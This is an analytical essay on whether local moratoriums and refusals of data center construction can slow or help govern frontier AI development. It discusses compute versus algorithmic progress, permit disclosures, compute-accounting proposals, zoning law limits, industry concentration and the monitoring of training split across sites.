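Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability, and that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). A shortage of data centers would therefore hurt Anthropic's research more than it would hurt its largest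 training run. This makes the longer delays more plausible than the simple formula suggests, though they would still require far more effective refusals than those so far.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If better algorithms are the cause, the sixfold estimate is out of date and a hardware slowdown would matter less. However, broader capability scores haven't sped up nearly as much.

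### What could still improve during a halt

If construction stopped, companies could still get more out of the models and chips they already have. Much of what an AI agent can do depends on the software around the model, which lets it run programs, check its answers and divide work among copies of itself. Developers can improve this software by writing code and instructions. Testing it takes far less compute than training a new model, and governments would struggle to detect the work. The gains may run out, especially if the best techniques need smarter models or a lot of compute. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still provide more than half of the usual yearly gain in capability, according to Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

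A halt could also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Suppose hardware stays frozen for two years while algorithms improve sixfold a year, and companies then take six months to reach the hardware level they would have had without the halt. Hardware and algorithms together would improve about 78-fold in those six months, compared with about fivefold in a normal half-year. Regulators would have had two extra years to prepare, but much less time to react once the new models appeared.

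Companies probably couldn't catch up quickly after a halt, because a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and gas turbines are scarce. They could shorten the wait by stockpiling chips and preparing sites. The risk of a rapid catch-up is greatest if a national halt ends on a single day. Scattered local refusals pose much less of this risk because they begin and end at different times. For the same reason, they do little to slow AI.

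### Whether refusals can win national rules

Refusals might influence AI policy more through the money they cost companies than through the computing they prevent. Delay is so expensive that developers should be willing to accept demanding rules in return for quick approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to offer faster reviews to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. A government could add independent testing of frontier models to those conditions.

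Nobody can make this bargain on behalf of the towns. Congress could offer AI companies permission to build in return for accepting safety rules, but it couldn't deliver that permission while hundreds of towns remained free to refuse. A resident of Piqua, Ohio, who objects to a 1.4-gigawatt campus would still object if the models trained there passed a federal test. To make the deal worth much to the companies, Congress would have to override local refusals, so the towns would lose the power that had created the leverage. The moratorium bill in Congress avoids this problem because Congress would both impose the halt and lift it.

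Opponents of data centers also aren't mainly asking for AI safety rules. The arguments in the Reddit posts that Koyama and colleagues analyzed fell into four groups: resources, siting and secrecy, political opposition to data centers (13%), and the accountability of politicians and companies (8%). None of the groups was about dangerous models. The companies' concessions so far have mostly matched these complaints.

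The local fights could still affect national AI policy, which the industry is spending heavily to influence. According to Brookings, a political fund called Leading the Future reportedly received $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Guardrails Alliance, which AI company employees organized to support stronger rules, relies on small donations. Companies have less need to bargain with current lawmakers if they can try to elect friendlier ones.

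AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down for reasons of their own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. One company's delay doesn't set the whole frontier back by six weeks, but local refusals have probably set it back by only days.

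### What local officials can learn from a permit

A permit application helps regulators find a data center. It usually gives the address, the size of the buildings, the backup generators and the cooling system. The utility knows how much power the site has requested, and a regulator can use that figure to estimate the number of chips. At the density of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, a 100-megawatt site could hold nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. To govern frontier AI, the regulator would also need to know what the chips are being used for.

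| What a compute regulator needs to know | What local officials typically learn |
|---|---|
| Where the large clusters of chips are | The address and maximum power demand |
| How many chips a site has, and of what kind | An estimate from the power demand |
| Who controls the computing | The developer's name, but often not the tenant's |
| Whether the chips are training models, running experiments or serving customers | Nothing |
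| What the resulting models can do | Nothing |
| Whether the company's account is true | Whether the building, generators and water use meet local rules |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to fill the gaps. Each company would log every computing job, recording the person or program that ran it, the type of chip, the chip-hours used, and the model, code or data involved. It would convert its use of different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. It might then publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

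In their example, a company normally spends about two-thirds of its compute on making AI more capable. During a slowdown, that share would fall to 20%, and 51% would go to serving customers. The data center could have the same chips and power supply in both cases, so town officials checking the permit and the electric meter might not notice the change.

Even a regulator with access to the logs would have to make hard judgments. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because a company might use outside computers or mislabel its research. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower definition so that companies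 can keep using compute for safety research and outside customers.

Measuring only one kind of training could also mislead a regulator. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 was more capable because of additional reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's internal capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan uses this example to argue that a limit based on text prediction alone could stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

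Companies disclose more than they used to, but outsiders still see little of the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually good access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. County boards can't always learn the name of a data center's tenant, so they are unlikely to get better access than METR did.

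Local disclosure could still help in a limited way. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), which is mainly about AI's environmental impact, recommends that companies report model sizes, how often they deploy models and how much computing each feature needs. Towns have no obvious way to collect that information. But if every permit named the tenant and the planned number of chips, governments would have the start of the registry that Sastry and colleagues suggest. A national law could require the same information without depending on hundreds of local boards.

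### Safety conditions in permits and agreements

A town could in principle approve a data center only if its operator met AI safety conditions, but the best-known local terms, such as Lancaster's, concern money, water, noise and electricity. The Seminole Nation's moratorium comes closer because it names generative AI, but it bars the technology rather than setting safety conditions.

The safety duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act aren't conditions of a building permit and don't depend on where the data center is. The moratorium bill in Congress would tie construction to AI safety by halting it until the federal government reviewed AI products before release.

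Most local governments probably can't impose AI safety conditions through zoning. Their powers come from the state and normally cover the effects of using a piece of land, such as noise, traffic and fire risk. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger the public, but the danger would be the same if the company had trained it 1,000 miles away, so a developer would argue that the town was regulating the tenant's business instead of the land.

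The Constitution could be another obstacle. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when a government demands property in return for a permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. The Court later extended the test to demands for money. Requiring AI models to be tested isn't clearly such a demand, but requiring payment for the testing might be.

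State and federal law may entirely prevent local governments from using refusals to govern frontier AI. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The White House's proposed ban on state regulation of AI development would presumably apply to towns too, despite its exception for zoning.

A contract gives a town more freedom, because a developer can agree to things the town couldn't order. A government that owns the land has more freedom still. A tribe leasing out trust land could require the operator to name every tenant, report the number of chips and end the lease of any tenant that broke a state AI safety law. The developer would have to write these terms into its leases with tenants, because the company that owns the building often isn't the one that trains the models.

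Someone would also have to check that the tenants complied. The utility in Fayetteville, Georgia, didn't know about one of a data center's water connections, so a small town probably couldn't audit a training run and would do better to rely on an outside evaluator or a state agency.

Even where the law lets a community make AI safety a condition of approving a project, the community has little reason to insist on it. If a county held out for a safety condition and the developer left, the county would lose all the tax revenue from the site, while most of the benefit of safer AI would have gone to people elsewhere. Another county could then accept the same project without the condition. Supporters of overriding local refusals complain that towns ignore benefits to outsiders, and safer AI is one of those benefits.

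### Companies that already have capacity

Widespread refusals would tend to favor companies that already have data centers, since most moratoriums exempt existing sites and many exempt projects under review. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If new capacity became scarce, Google could keep using its own while a new competitor paid more to rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how a company with more compute can extend its lead by training better models, winning more customers, and using the revenue and better internal tools to develop the next generation.

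Local refusals could make frontier AI easier to regulate if they left fewer companies developing it. A regulator would have fewer companies to inspect and could more easily get them all to agree to a common limit. But those companies would also be richer and harder to punish, and a government that depended on their models might hesitate to shut one down. Sastry and colleagues count concentration of power among the risks of compute governance for similar reasons.

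Current refusals are probably too few to change the industry much in this way. They can also hurt the largest companies, which propose many of the biggest campuses. A startup that rents a few thousand chips, by contrast, doesn't need a gigawatt site and may never have to go through a zoning hearing.

### Smaller sites and foreign ones

Local limits on data center size could make computing harder to monitor by encouraging companies to spread it across more sites. Computing has been concentrating in fewer, larger sites, and the record for capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That helps regulators, who can inspect one large campus more easily than 40 small ones. A 25-megawatt limit like the one in Trenton, Ohio, gives a developer a reason to build several data centers just under the limit.

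Each of those sites could still hold about 12,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the change wouldn't hide the sites. The greater danger is that companies get better at training one model across many sites. Barnett warns that this could let a developer assemble a dangerous amount of compute from clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. A regulator could lower the size at which monitoring starts, but would then have many more sites to inspect.

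Moving between US states would change much less. A company that builds in Texas after a refusal in Ohio keeps the same duties under California's and New York's AI laws. It may face weaker pollution rules, as xAI did in Mississippi, but those rules have little to do with its models' capabilities.

A move abroad could matter more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. Barnett worries that a state might refuse international inspections, particularly of military data centers. If enough chips were in such states, other countries couldn't trust an agreement to limit training.

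For now the United States has some control over projects that move to the Gulf, because companies need its permission to send advanced chips there. It could make inspections or reports on training runs a condition of the export license, though the condition would be useful only if the UAE let the inspectors in. No federal agency licenses data centers in the United States, so a project that was refused there and moved to the UAE might need a federal approval it could have avoided by staying.
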